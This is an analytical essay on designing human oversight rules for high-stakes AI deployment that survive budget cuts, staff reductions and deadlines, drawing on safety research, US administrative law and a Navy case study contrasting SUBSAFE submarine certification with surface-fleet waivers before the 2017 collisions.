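# Oversight rules that survive budget cuts, staff reductions and shortened schedules in high-stakes AI deployment

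## How cuts and deadlines weaken oversight, and what resisting them requires

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to keep its risks down. Examples include a radiologist checking a program's reading of a brain scan, a caseworker reviewing a computed benefit decision before it takes effect, and an officer who must approve a target that software has suggested. By "deliberate" they mean that somebody has to hold the job, with training for it and a place in the organisation. They also count the time available for review as a component of oversight, alongside the people and the software.

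Checking takes paid staff and time, and the output usually keeps flowing without it, so it is easy to cut when an organisation comes under *efficiency pressure*, a demand to do the same work, or more, with less money, fewer people or less time. If anything prevents the cut, it is an *oversight constraint*, meaning a rule, office, licence or technical limit that the organisation must satisfy before it may use a system or keep using it. Many organisations have such constraints on paper, but it is harder to tell which ones still change what people do once obeying them becomes expensive.

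*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves the word "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure, and uses "oversight" for work at the level of policy and management, or after the event. Most policy writing doesn't separate the two. The distinction is useful because it shows that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some control to work through, since an auditor who can't stop anything can only describe the damage.

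### Four ways to lose a check

A budget cut is the most obvious way to weaken oversight, because the office can no longer pay for test equipment, outside experts or access to data. Losing staff does similar harm and takes longer to repair, because experienced people take their knowledge with them and new hires need months or years to catch up. *Hollowing out* means that an office loses the people, money, data or access it needs while its legal existence and duties stay the same. Critics feared this would happen to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office after its 2025 staff cut.

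Even without staff cuts, an earlier deadline or a larger caseload leaves reviewers less time for each case. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for points the system had wrongly awarded, concentrating on borderline cases, or picking answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Looking for wrongly awarded points is a sensible way to use limited time, but picking enjoyable answers is not, and a supervisor reading the log might not be able to tell which a reviewer had done. These are participants' own accounts from a small design exercise, so they tell us more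 about how people cope with too little time than about how many errors they miss.

Oversight can also lapse without any cuts, when managers reorganise the work and leave no one responsible for a check. They might relabel a decision as "advisory" so that the review rule stops applying, or merge two teams and forget that one used to audit the other. Gaube and colleagues recommend spreading oversight over several layers: an operator corrects single outputs, developers watch for a decline in the model over weeks, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. That is probably good advice, but a reorganisation can break any of the handovers between layers. For example, a radiologist may go on flagging errors long after the person who collected the flags has moved to another department.

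### Drift towards the boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) models how normal, reasonable effort can lead to danger without anyone choosing it. Jens Rasmussen had spent decades working on industrial safety at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. The paper describes daily work as a point moving around inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes broke; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, the work is no longer safe.

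People constantly vary how they do their jobs in small ways, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Two pressures give these variations a direction. Management supplies a "cost gradient", a steady push towards cheaper ways of working, and workers find an "effort gradient" towards easier ones. Together they move the work towards the safety boundary, and an accident may follow if the work crosses it and the crossing can't be undone.

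Hazardous systems usually have several defences in a row, so that one can fail harmlessly. Rasmussen points out that because a breach of one defence has no immediate visible effect, nobody gets a warning, and under cost pressure the defences tend to decay together. How safe one person's shortcut is depends on which shortcuts other people have already taken. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The causal diagram includes excess passengers, overloaded trucks, a harbour berth that forced a change in docking procedure, time pressure from operations managers and the working patterns of the crew. Each department was making savings in its own area without being able to see their combined effect.

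Rasmussen then compares remedies. A wider safety margin tends to disappear because people adapt to it and use up the slack. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to cut costs, but only while someone sustains them. Rasmussen prefers to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise coping there. Managers also need accurate information about the state of the work, because "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

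The model contains no measured quantities, and much of its support comes from reconstructions of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which leave out organisations that drifted and then pulled back. Still, it explains why leaders' good intentions are weak protection, and it gives a reason to prefer definite limits over general appeals to be careful.

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, describes the same thing from the point of view of the person doing the job. *The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013) defines the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off as the choice people and organisations practically always make between spending resources on preparing an activity and spending them on doing it. Nobody can maximise both. Familiar shortcuts include "looks fine", "normally OK, no need to check" and "will be checked by someone else". When one person relies on "will be checked by someone else"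 and the next relies on "has been checked by someone else", a double check can turn into no check, even though both are behaving quite normally.

Shortcuts also save time. Hollnagel timed radio calls from air traffic controllers handling arrivals at Frankfurt. The standard wording took about 4.7 seconds and a clipped, non-standard version about 3.0. With roughly 14 transmissions per arrival and 50 arrivals an hour, saving one second per call frees about 11 minutes an hour, which matters at an airport that busy. Shortcuts nearly always work, which hides their risk. Hollnagel retells a 1931 accident report about a saw operator who pushed boards past the blade by hand, against instructions, more than 1,500 times before losing a thumb.

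In a passage from his book on the principle, excerpted online in 2014, Hollnagel warns that if everyone tried to be thorough, the effect on output would be devastating and safety would not necessarily improve. He suggests insisting on thoroughness at transitions between parts of a system when people know those transitions are critical. In an AI system, the point where a recommendation becomes an action is an obvious candidate.

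### Failing open and failing closed

A constraint is *fail-closed* if the activity stops or shrinks when the reviewers are missing, and *fail-open* if the activity continues unchecked.

In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 recommendations a day and a proper review of each takes 12 minutes, for a total of 12,000 minutes. A reviewer has 360 usable minutes a day, so the office needs 34 reviewers (12,000 ÷ 360 = 33.3). A cut leaves it with 10, who have 3,600 minutes a day between them.

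If the rule requires only that a person review every recommendation, the office can spread the 3,600 minutes over all 1,000 cases, at 3.6 minutes each. This rule is fail-open, because every file still carries a reviewer's signature and the office can truthfully report that people reviewed 100% of cases. A fail-closed rule ties volume to reviewing capacity, so 10 reviewers at 30 cases each can clear 300 a day, and the other 700 recommendations have no effect until someone has reviewed them.

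A reorganisation can imitate the closed version very well. Suppose the office declares 700 of the daily recommendations "low risk" and exempts them from review. Ten reviewers now suffice for the remaining 300, each of which gets its full 12 minutes. The review statistics match those of the capped office exactly. The difference lies in the other 700, which now take effect with no review at all, so an inspector who asks only about the quality of reviews will miss it. (The exemption might even be justified, if someone had tested those 700 and found them harmless. The timing would be suspicious.)

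### Nine design elements

Designers have fairly few methods for making a constraint hold. The table lists nine of them, with the pressure each one counters and how people are most likely to get around it.

| Design element | Pressure it counters | How an organisation could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty: a statute orders the check or creates a *statutory office*, which only the legislature can abolish | Reorganisation, and changes of leadership | Keep the office and starve it, or read the duty narrowly |
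| *Staffing floor*: a legal minimum of qualified people on duty, without whom the activity may not run | Staff cuts | Lower the standard for "qualified", lengthen shifts, obtain exemptions |
| *Capacity-linked limit*: a cap on the volume of activity that falls when the number of qualified overseers falls | Staff cuts and rising volume | Shorten the assumed review time, or reclassify cases so that they need no review |
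| Separate funding: money that the overseen manager, or the yearly budget round, cannot withhold | Budget cuts | Add duties without adding income, or make the overseer depend on fees from those it oversees |
| Separate reporting lines, including an *independent technical authority*: engineers who set and waive technical requirements and do not answer to the manager responsible for cost and schedule | Cost and deadline pressure passed down by a manager | Leave the overseers out of meetings, or let project managers decide their promotions |
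| Protection from dismissal | Retaliation for a finding that costs money or time | Transfer the person, cut the person's staff, or wait for the term to end |
| Stop authority: named people may halt the activity | Deadlines | Consult them only when stopping has become unthinkable, or punish the first person who stops something |
| Costly or public *waivers*: formal permissions to proceed without meeting a requirement, which need a senior signature, an expiry date or publication | Deadlines, and the slow spread of exceptions | Grant them in bulk, renew them automatically, keep them secret |
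| Outside enforcement: a court, regulator or other body can compel compliance | Any of the four, when insiders have given way | Withhold information, stall, or weaken the enforcer |

A staffing floor and a capacity-linked limit are easy to confuse. If the invented office had only 10 reviewers left, a floor of 20 would stop all work, while a capacity-linked limit would still allow 300 cases a day. A floor suits work that can't be done safely in small amounts, such as running a reactor. Managers may have less reason to fight a capacity-linked limit because it lets some work continue.

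A legal duty protects an office's existence better than its usefulness. The Asterisk essay *AI policy must fail gracefully* gives two American examples. President Biden's executive order on AI rested on presidential authority alone, and the Trump administration rescinded it in its first week. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, had the stronger protection of a statute from 1972, but Congress still stopped funding it in 1995.

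Separate funding is an obvious way to protect oversight from budget cuts, but its record is mixed. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, charges its member banks for its running costs and doesn't depend on a yearly grant from Congress. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had a much weaker protection, which let it send its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the White House. By 2010 it had still gone decades without a significant increase after inflation. Money from outside the budget helps only if those who pay can't switch to another regulator. Two American banking regulators were funded by the banks they supervised, and banks could move from one to the other. The regulators competed to attract them, partly by using their powers to override state consumer-protection laws.

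Protection from dismissal recently lost much of its legal basis in the United States. Since 1935 a Supreme Court precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had let Congress bar presidents from removing certain agency heads without good cause. The Court overruled it by 6 votes to 3 on June 29, 2026, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), reads the decision as letting the president remove the heads of most independent agencies at will, though the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a companion case. Emergency rulings over the previous year or so had already let the president dismiss members of the labour relations board, the board that hears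 federal employees' appeals, and the product safety commission, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Anyone designing federal oversight of AI now has to assume that the head of the oversight body can be dismissed over an unwelcome finding.

That makes reporting lines more important. The White House budget office usually coordinates what the executive branch tells Congress, which gives the president a say in it. *Independent-reporting requirements* are provisions that exclude the president from that process. *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*, a law review note, collects and describes them. They can't save anyone's job, but they may get a warning to Congress before the person who wrote it leaves.

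Rasmussen had doubts about separate safety staff. The paper describes a move from detailed rules, which took American regulators six to ten years to write, to general objectives that companies meet in their own way. Rasmussen argues that safety then becomes one criterion among several in ordinary management decisions, making the traditional separate safety organisation obsolete. The point about slow rules is a good one and applies even more to AI. But if managers weigh safety against cost and schedule, Rasmussen's own model predicts that safety will lose ground. An independent technical authority seems a reasonable response, provided its engineers stay close enough to the work to understand it.

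As an example of outside enforcement, Asterisk describes a bill to protect people who report dangers from AI systems. If the Department of Labor fails to decide a complaint within 180 days, the employee may go directly to federal court. This gives employees recourse when the department is understaffed or hostile. The department could still issue a rushed, badly reasoned decision on day 179, but that decision would be on the record.

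No one knows with much confidence which combination of these devices works best, and most of the advice has come from reasoning about incentives. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, a review of legal scholarship on the subject, treated America's 2010 financial reforms as an unusual opportunity to see how theoretical intuitions about agency structure would work in practice.

### The case against binding constraints

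The deepest objection to making rules hard to undo is democratic, because a government that does so is governing after it has left office. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, define entrenchment broadly, as making political change more difficult than it otherwise would or should be. It can be formal, as with a statute that declares itself unrepealable, which American legislatures are not allowed to pass. It can also be functional, as with Social Security, the US public pension. No legal barrier protects the program, but President Roosevelt designed it to create millions of defenders, and it has been very hard to cut. Critics of entrenchment say that it takes power from later majorities and makes mistakes hard to correct. They give the hypothetical example of a law that defunds all nuclear weapons for ten years, followed by a threat that only nuclear weapons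 could deter.

Levinson and Sachs set out the replies without fully endorsing them. Entrenchment can lock in a bad policy, but it can also protect a good one from mistaken or self-interested reversal. Stability is also valuable because, for example, a government that can credibly commit to repaying its debts borrows more cheaply. They add that functional entrenchment raises the same worries as formal entrenchment, though courts police only the latter.

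The objection has little force against an ordinary statute that requires human review, because the next legislature can repeal the statute by an ordinary vote. The statute only prevents the review from being dropped without such a vote, so successors keep their democratic choice but have to repeal openly and take the blame. The objection is stronger against separate funding, which removes the annual budget vote, one of the main ways elected officials control unelected ones. It is also stronger against protection from dismissal, where a majority of the Supreme Court has now accepted a constitutional version of the objection.

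Constraints can also protect waste. A staffing floor may keep 34 people reviewing cases after a better tool has reduced the work to what five could handle, and an office with a guaranteed income has little reason to economise. The usual remedy is to put an expiry date on the rule or tie the required number of staff to measured workload. Expiry dates are a weaker safeguard than they seem. Levinson and Sachs describe the American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which were due to lapse in 2010 but whose design created political pressure to extend them. Workload formulas seem better, though someone has to make sure the workload is measured honestly.

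Blocking a useful system also does harm, as an example from the invented office illustrates. Suppose that 5% of the system's recommendations are wrong, that a 12-minute review catches 80% of the errors, and that a 3.6-minute review catches 30%. With 10 reviewers and no cap, 50 wrong recommendations arrive each day, reviewers catch 15, and 35 take effect. With the cap, 300 recommendations arrive, 15 of them wrong. Reviewers catch 12 and 3 take effect, which is 32 fewer errors a day. But 700 people wait, 665 of whom would have received a correct decision, and the queue grows by another 700 the next day.

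Whether that's a good trade depends on how much harm the delay does and whether a mistake can be reversed. Delaying an air strike is very different from delaying a family's food benefits. A visible queue may give managers a reason to hire, as defenders of fail-closed rules also argue, but the applicants suffer first and may have little influence over the budget. A fail-closed rule for public benefits therefore needs an added safeguard, such as provisional payment while a case waits.

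The last objection is that binding rules lead to box-ticking. Manheim and Homewood describe automated systems that include people only to tick a box and are not designed to let their judgment count. Gaube and colleagues think such arrangements can be worse than useless, because they create an illusion of control and leave a person responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. More rules may not help. Hollnagel notes that emergency surgery for a broken hip involves about 75 guidelines and policies, and Rasmussen observes that workers who follow every rule to the letter are, in practice, on strike. Hollnagel also offers the best reply to the objection, which is to have few binding constraints and put them at critical transitions. Even then, a reviewer can look at a screen for 12 minutes and approve whatever is on it. None of the nine elements prevents that, though time and authority at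 least make real review possible.

The legal scholar Rachel Barkow proposed structuring agencies to insulate them from the industries they regulate. Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, replied that this leaves open what to do about an agency that an industry has already captured, and that Congress might take a very long time to restructure it. Oversight that cuts have already badly weakened presents the same problem. Such protections are easier to build in at the start, when nobody yet knows what burdens they will impose.

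### Telling whether a constraint held

A constraint *held* if, under pressure, people stopped, slowed or changed the activity as the constraint required. The pressure must have been real, such as a budget cut or a deadline that someone wanted to meet. Obeying the constraint must have meant giving something up, and the activity would not have changed without it. If engineers block a launch for a safety reason on a day when bad weather would have stopped it anyway, the blocked launch is weak evidence that the safety constraint held.

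This excludes much of what organisations offer as evidence, including the existence of an office, the number of reports it wrote and the share of cases that carry a signature. Waivers can be part of a healthy system, as in the US Navy's programme for certifying submarines as safe to dive, if the person who grants them sometimes refuses, but a requirement has not held if everyone gets a waiver.

Serious accidents are too rare for a simple count to show whether cuts have weakened safety. Hollnagel gives the frequency of damage to a nuclear reactor's core as about one in 20,000 reactor-years. In a fleet of 100 reactors watched for 20 years, or 2,000 reactor-years, the expected number of such events is 0.1, and the chance of seeing none is about 90%. If staff cuts tripled the risk, the expected number would rise to 0.3, but the chance of seeing none would still be about 74%, so 20 years without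 core damage would be only weak evidence that the fleet was well run.

Successes also leave few records. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a disaster, while a cancelled operation may get only a line in the minutes. Hollnagel complains that people take good outcomes for granted and rarely analyse them. The public record therefore leans towards constraints that failed, and the successes it includes are often self-reported. The most useful evidence is a dated event in which an organisation gave something up to keep a constraint, such as a refused waiver, a grounded vehicle, or a cap that was lowered when reviewers left.

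## Submarine safety certification and the surface fleet's waivers

The US Navy's submarines and surface warships have the same leadership, compete for the same money, and have both had more work than they could easily handle, but their safety rules worked very differently. A submarine whose safety certification lapses may not dive, and the Navy has left submarines in port for years because of this. Destroyers often sailed in the 2010s even though their crews' training certifications had lapsed.

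### The loss of USS *Thresher*

On April 10, 1963, USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States. All 129 people aboard died. After the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, Congress held a hearing that examined naval safety programmes as models for NASA. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given at that hearing, describes what the Navy thinks happened to *Thresher*.

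A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, where the crew couldn't reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Spray short-circuited the electrical systems, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to rise by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on a "not-to-delay" basis, which presumably meant the tests could not hold up the ship. About 14% of the tested joints were substandard. If the untested joints were no better, more than 400 joints were substandard in total. The submarine went to sea anyway, so the inspection was fail-open. Investigators also found that records of the work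 were incomplete or missing.

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could go. It created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, 54 days after the sinking and issued the certification requirements that December.

### How a submarine earns and keeps its certificate

SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to the watertightness of the hull and the systems a crew needs to control flooding and return to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that this limit makes the programme more practical and acceptable, because the extra strictness applies only where it helps a submarine get home in an emergency.

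The Navy marks out those critical parts in a set of drawings, and everything inside the boundary needs *objective quality evidence*, meaning a statement of fact that someone can verify from an observation, measurement or test. For a weld, the evidence includes a form describing the work, the results of tests that don't damage the metal, and the signature of the person responsible. The welder must also be qualified in that procedure. If the evidence is missing, the Navy can't certify the work, however good it was. The programme doesn't use probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the chance of a failure, because people usually can't verify the estimate.

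Three offices within Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, divide the authority. A programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and quality, but may choose only from designs that the independent technical authority has approved. The technical authority sets requirements and decides on waivers. A separate safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE, audits compliance and may challenge the other two.

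After construction or a major overhaul, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the technical and safety offices present. The manager or either office can halt the process until a problem is fixed. The Navy reviews the submarine again after sea trials, before allowing unrestricted operations. Sullivan told Congress that waivers were the exception but gave no figures, so it is hard to judge how often the technical authority refuses one.

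Keeping the certificate takes continuing work. Anyone who opens a system inside the boundary must document the job and sign for it, and critical parts need inspection at set intervals. Only a shipyard can do some of these inspections. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Navy Readiness* (2026), a submarine needs a current certification for unrestricted operations to submerge. This requirement makes the system fail-closed. The periodic inspections began in 1969 to keep USS *Queenfish* operating for an extra year, so they can also give engineers grounds for safely extending a limit.

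Auditors check individual submarines, the organisations that work on them, and headquarters. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE facilities and the rest from headquarters. Leveson warns elsewhere in the book that outside firms may go easy on the organisations that hire them. Using peers avoids that problem, but peers who will audit each other in turn have their own reasons to be lenient.

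The Navy also requires annual training, in which staff watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns work only while someone sustains them, and yearly training is at least a way to do that.

### Losses before and after 1963

Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years (Leveson counts 15). Between 1963 and about 2010, where Leveson's chart ends, the Navy lost one submarine, which had no SUBSAFE certificate.

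Those totals exaggerate the improvement, because losses had already become rarer before SUBSAFE. Leveson lists only three between the end of the Second World War and the program's start, including *Thresher*, or about one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about eight submarines in the next 47 years, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 0.3%. Including *Thresher* is arguably unfair, since its loss is the reason for starting the comparison in 1963. Without it, the expected number is a little over five and the chance is about 3%.

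So the drop is probably real, though a baseline of two or three accidents is small. It is less clear how much of the drop SUBSAFE caused. Submarine design changed a great deal over those decades, and the older total includes every kind of peacetime loss, while SUBSAFE deals only with flooding and recovery.

USS *Scorpion*, the later loss, sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Leveson explains that it had no certificate because its SUBSAFE inspections had been deferred. The submarine was due for a major overhaul in 1967, but the Navy was looking for ways to shorten overhauls because of the Cold War. The Chief of Naval Operations, the service's top officer, allowed a reduced overhaul and deferred the inspections. *Scorpion* went back to sea without the new emergency blow system that the Navy considered necessary after *Thresher*. SUBSAFE had itself added to the pressure, because its quality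 requirements and stricter inspections had made critical parts such as seawater piping scarce.

A later investigation of the wreckage found that the most likely cause was one of *Scorpion*'s own torpedoes exploding inside the submarine. SUBSAFE wouldn't have prevented that, so the loss is little evidence of whether skipping the inspections was deadly. The constraint still failed in 1967, because the Navy put off a safety requirement under time pressure and sent the submarine to sea. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine, but that record doesn't show whether the constraint held, because it leaves out submarines that sailed without certification.

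A more direct test of SUBSAFE came in January 2005, when USS *San Francisco* crashed head-on into an underwater mountain. One crew member died and several were injured. The pressure hull held, the emergency blow system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. People in SUBSAFE regard this as a success, and in their terms it was, though the programme does nothing to prevent such collisions.

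### Submarines that could not dive

The rule faced a longer test in the 2010s, when the Navy's shipyards could no longer keep up with maintenance. The best-known case is the attack submarine USS *Boise*. Trevithick (2026) gives the timeline in *Navy Calls It Quits On Attack Submarine USS Boise's Never Ending Overhaul*. The Navy planned to begin an overhaul in 2013 but had no shipyard space. *Boise* returned from its last deployment in January 2015 and lost its dive certification in 2017. It didn't enter a dry dock until 2021, and the Navy didn't sign a contract for the full overhaul until 2024.

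On April 10, 2026, the Navy abandoned the overhaul of the submarine USS *Boise*. It said in *Navy announces inactivation of USS Boise (SSN 764)* (U.S. Navy, 2026) that the workers and money would go to other priorities, including new submarines. The Navy Secretary told Talcott (*Navy takes nuclear-powered sub offline after $800 million cost run-up*, 2026) that *Boise* had cost almost $800 million, with only 22% of the overhaul complete. Defense One (2026) puts spending on repairs at $1.6 billion.

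*Boise* wasn't the only one. Defense Daily reported that Admiral William Moran, then the Navy's second-highest officer, acknowledged that USS *San Juan* and USS *Charlotte* had also lost their certification to dive. GAO's 2026 report adds up the time that attack submarines lost to maintenance problems in fiscal years 2016 to 2025:

| Type of lost time | Days | Estimated cost | Connection with certification |
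|---|---|---|---|
| Active submarines waiting for a shipyard | 8,906 | $1.98 billion | They may not conduct normal operations because their certification has lapsed |
| Submarines waiting to be decommissioned | 3,287 | $722 million | Theirs has lapsed too, but the Navy doesn't plan to use them again |
| Late completion of work in the shipyard | 6,494 | $1.46 billion | None directly |

The total is 18,687 days and about $4.2 billion, but only the first row, about 24 years of submarine time, is a fair measure of what the Navy gave up by obeying the rule. A shortage of shipyard space caused the delays, and the certification rule kept the submarines in port instead of letting them dive with overdue inspections.

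This is strong evidence that the constraint held. American commanders request attack submarines more than almost anything else the Navy has, and the idle ones generally had full crews, so the Navy was paying for submarines it couldn't use. A cautious admiral might have kept some of them in port even without the rule, but the Navy had 8,906 days of opportunities to break it if it had been willing to.

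The Navy has a legitimate way to move the limit. Officials told GAO that they routinely assess whether a submarine can safely operate beyond its planned life. In September 2025 they projected that extensions for two submarines would avoid 1,715 days of idle time, though the extensions still needed approval. Assessing the submarine seems healthier than simply waiving the missing inspection, provided the engineers can refuse an extension.

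The queue of idle submarines may have pushed the Navy to add shipyard capacity, though slowly. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (November 2018) counted 10,363 days of idle time and maintenance delay since fiscal year 2008. A month later, the Navy told Congress that more shipyard workers, better training and the use of private yards would eliminate idle time by the end of fiscal year 2023. Instead, idle time for active submarines peaked at 1,518 days in 2022, then fell to 166 in 2025. Fabey's *US Navy notes improvements in submarine force maintenance and operational availability* reports that the admiral in charge of submarine programmes also points to recovered operating days.

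Meanwhile, the queue of submarines awaiting decommissioning grew. USS *Pasadena*, which can no longer dive, is due to wait 1,414 days, with a crew aboard, for a dry dock, at a cost of more than $300 million. GAO expects 15 more submarines to join the queue by 2030, costing $3.1 billion. The certification rule prevents unsafe dives but doesn't require the Navy to fund enough shipyard capacity.

### Reasons to doubt the record

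Documentary proof depends on the honesty of the people who write the documents. The defence news site TWZ has reported that a metallurgist admitted to falsifying strength tests on Navy submarine steel for 36 years. If that went on for so long, the audits weren't catching it. The Navy didn't lose a certified submarine in that time, but we can't tell from that record alone whether the steel was good enough anyway, the designs had room for error, or crews were lucky.

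The programme has also drifted. In the mid-1980s, after several component failures and poor audit results, the Navy had a group of senior experts review it. They found that past success had caused complacency and that people had started to treat standards as goals. The Navy had made the safety and quality office independent in September 1985, and from 1986 auditors examined whole organisations, including headquarters, instead of only individual ships. Leveson calls the three-way division of power the cornerstone of SUBSAFE, but the safety office became independent 22 years into the programme, so something else, perhaps the requirements themselves, must explain the good record before then.

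Cuts can also reach the people who decide whether a submarine is safe. Facing staff reductions and an ageing workforce, Naval Sea Systems Command hired more than 1,000 engineers from 1998, but its net gain was only 300. Sullivan testified in 2003 that further compulsory reductions were still causing difficulty, and he was concerned about whether the command could keep providing adequate technical support and quality checks for construction and maintenance. Losing that expertise could weaken even a fail-closed constraint, because the Navy could go on issuing certificates that were weaker evidence of safety.

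The most recent outside check, the Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026), judged oversight effective, but it covered only three *Virginia*-class submarines that happened to be in port. In June 2023, a squadron's auditors had rated USS *New Hampshire*'s SUBSAFE programme below standards and listed six deficiencies. The crew corrected them within the required 15 or 60 days, and a checklist showed that no urgent problem remained before the submarine sailed. The auditors found real faults, but nobody had to postpone a mission, so this is a weaker test than the case of USS *Boise*.

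Evaluators read only four packages of maintenance records, from two of the three submarines, because the third had gone to sea. One of the 15 recommendations from headquarters audits in 2024 and 2025 remained open in April 2026. It concerned a failure to keep certain records properly, which is an awkward weakness in a programme that relies so heavily on records. The inspector general also counts it as a success that no SUBSAFE problem stopped a submarine from starting its mission, but this could be the result of either good maintenance or checks that were too lenient.

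Survivorship bias is another problem. People study SUBSAFE because it succeeded, and Leveson offers more than a dozen reasons for the success, from written requirements to shared culture, without a failed programme to compare it with. Some unsuccessful programmes may have had most of the same features. SUBSAFE's narrow scope probably improves its record partly by excluding accidents such as fires and collisions from the count. The narrow scope probably also keeps the strict rules cheap enough to enforce, and only this second effect is a reason to copy it.

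### The surface fleet in 2017

In the summer of 2017, two collisions killed 17 American sailors, seven aboard the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* and ten aboard USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore. Both ships were based in Yokosuka, Japan.

Cruiser and destroyer crews need certifications in skills such as seamanship and air warfare. In September 2017, *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017) gave the Senate GAO's figures for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan. The share of their certifications that had expired rose from 7% in January 2015 to 37% in June 2017, and more than two-thirds of those expired by June 2017 had been out of date for at least five months. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired seamanship certifications. *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (The Maritime Executive, 2017) reported that *Fitzgerald* lacked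 all ten of its warfare certifications and *McCain* lacked six. The Navy objected to these findings. An expired certificate doesn't prove that a crew was incompetent, or that better training would have prevented either ship's collision.

The crews had little chance to keep up with training. The Navy had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 in 2017 but still kept about 100 deployed, so each ship had to spend more time away. The Navy responded in part by basing more ships abroad. Planned schedules set aside 26% of the time for training on cruisers and destroyers based in the United States, but none on those based in Japan. Crews in Japan had to fit training in while under way or in the short gaps between voyages, which Navy staff called "train on the margins".

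The Navy had also cut crews in the early 2000s to save money, and GAO found no analysis to support the cuts. Some sailors worked more than 100 hours a week, while the official workweek used for planning left out much of their work in port. The smaller crews couldn't maintain the ships properly, and the extra operating costs exceeded the savings. A legal minimum for staffing, like the one for nuclear control rooms, would at least have forced someone to defend the cuts.

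Ships that didn't meet the requirements could sail under a *risk assessment and mitigation plan*. Many ships at sea had one. In a progress report on its reforms, the U.S. Navy (2019) admits that these plans allowed ships to operate without the training and equipment that its instructions and good seamanship required. The plans were waivers that made the certification rule fail-open, meaning that a ship without a certificate could still leave port once the risk was documented.

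Any single plan might have been reasonable, since a ship with one expired certificate and an experienced captain is probably fine for a month. But when most of the ships in a port have such plans and the next training period never comes, sailing with expired certificates becomes normal practice. The Navy's review of the accidents reached a similar conclusion. Admiral John Richardson, then Chief of Naval Operations, said in a statement quoted by ExecutiveGov that rising pressure to meet operational demands had led commanders to "rationalize declining standards".

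GAO warned the Navy in May 2015 that ships in Japan had no dedicated training periods, and recommended a sustainable schedule. The Defense Department agreed and said that year that it had developed one. In August 2017, officials told GAO that the new schedule for cruisers and destroyers in Japan was still under review. By then the department had carried out only one of the 14 recommendations that Pendleton summarised. GAO had good information and could publish it, but had no power to keep a ship in port.

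If the Navy had applied a SUBSAFE-style rule to seamanship in June 2017, only three of the 11 ships in Japan could have sailed, which helps explain why commanders preferred waivers. The rule would have been much less disruptive in early 2015, when few certificates had expired and the Navy could have fixed the schedule while most of the ships kept working. By granting waivers instead, the Navy let expired certificates accumulate until enforcing such a rule seemed impossible.

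### What the Navy changed

The Navy cancelled all the mitigation plans in October 2017 and rebuilt the process for certifying ships for sea. Someone must now notify a four-star fleet commander of any operation outside the surface force commander's rules. This makes exceptions more embarrassing and means a senior officer can't claim not to have known about them. Notification is still weaker than requiring permission, and the fleet commander also has to supply ships for operations. On SUBSAFE matters, by contrast, an engineer who isn't responsible for the schedule decides whether to grant an exception.

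Other changes came closer to the submarine model. A U.S. Navy list of reforms from 2018 includes a new command responsible for the readiness of warships in Japan, checks on officers' ship-handling skills and a council to oversee the reforms. Separating readiness from daily operations seems sensible, because the people who certify a crew shouldn't also have to find enough ships for missions.

How well these reforms have lasted is uncertain. *We Are At Risk of Forgetting the Lessons of the 2017 Collisions* (2025), a commentary from the maritime security organisation CIMSEC, says that the Navy marked all 112 corrective actions from its review complete within two or three years and built a system to make them last, but argues that a series of very serious accidents in the previous year casts doubt on the results. A ship missing a deployment because its crew wasn't ready would be better evidence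 that the reforms have held than a completed checklist.

The comparison with submarines has limits. SUBSAFE mostly certifies equipment, and an inspector can test a valve more easily than a crew's judgment in a crowded strait at night. Flooding can also kill everyone aboard a submarine within minutes, which makes the danger easier to take seriously. Training on a destroyer declines gradually, and each safe voyage makes the next waiver look reasonable. Still, the Navy had certificates for both submarines and surface ships, and it chose to treat only the submarine certificates as permission to operate.

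### Naval Reactors

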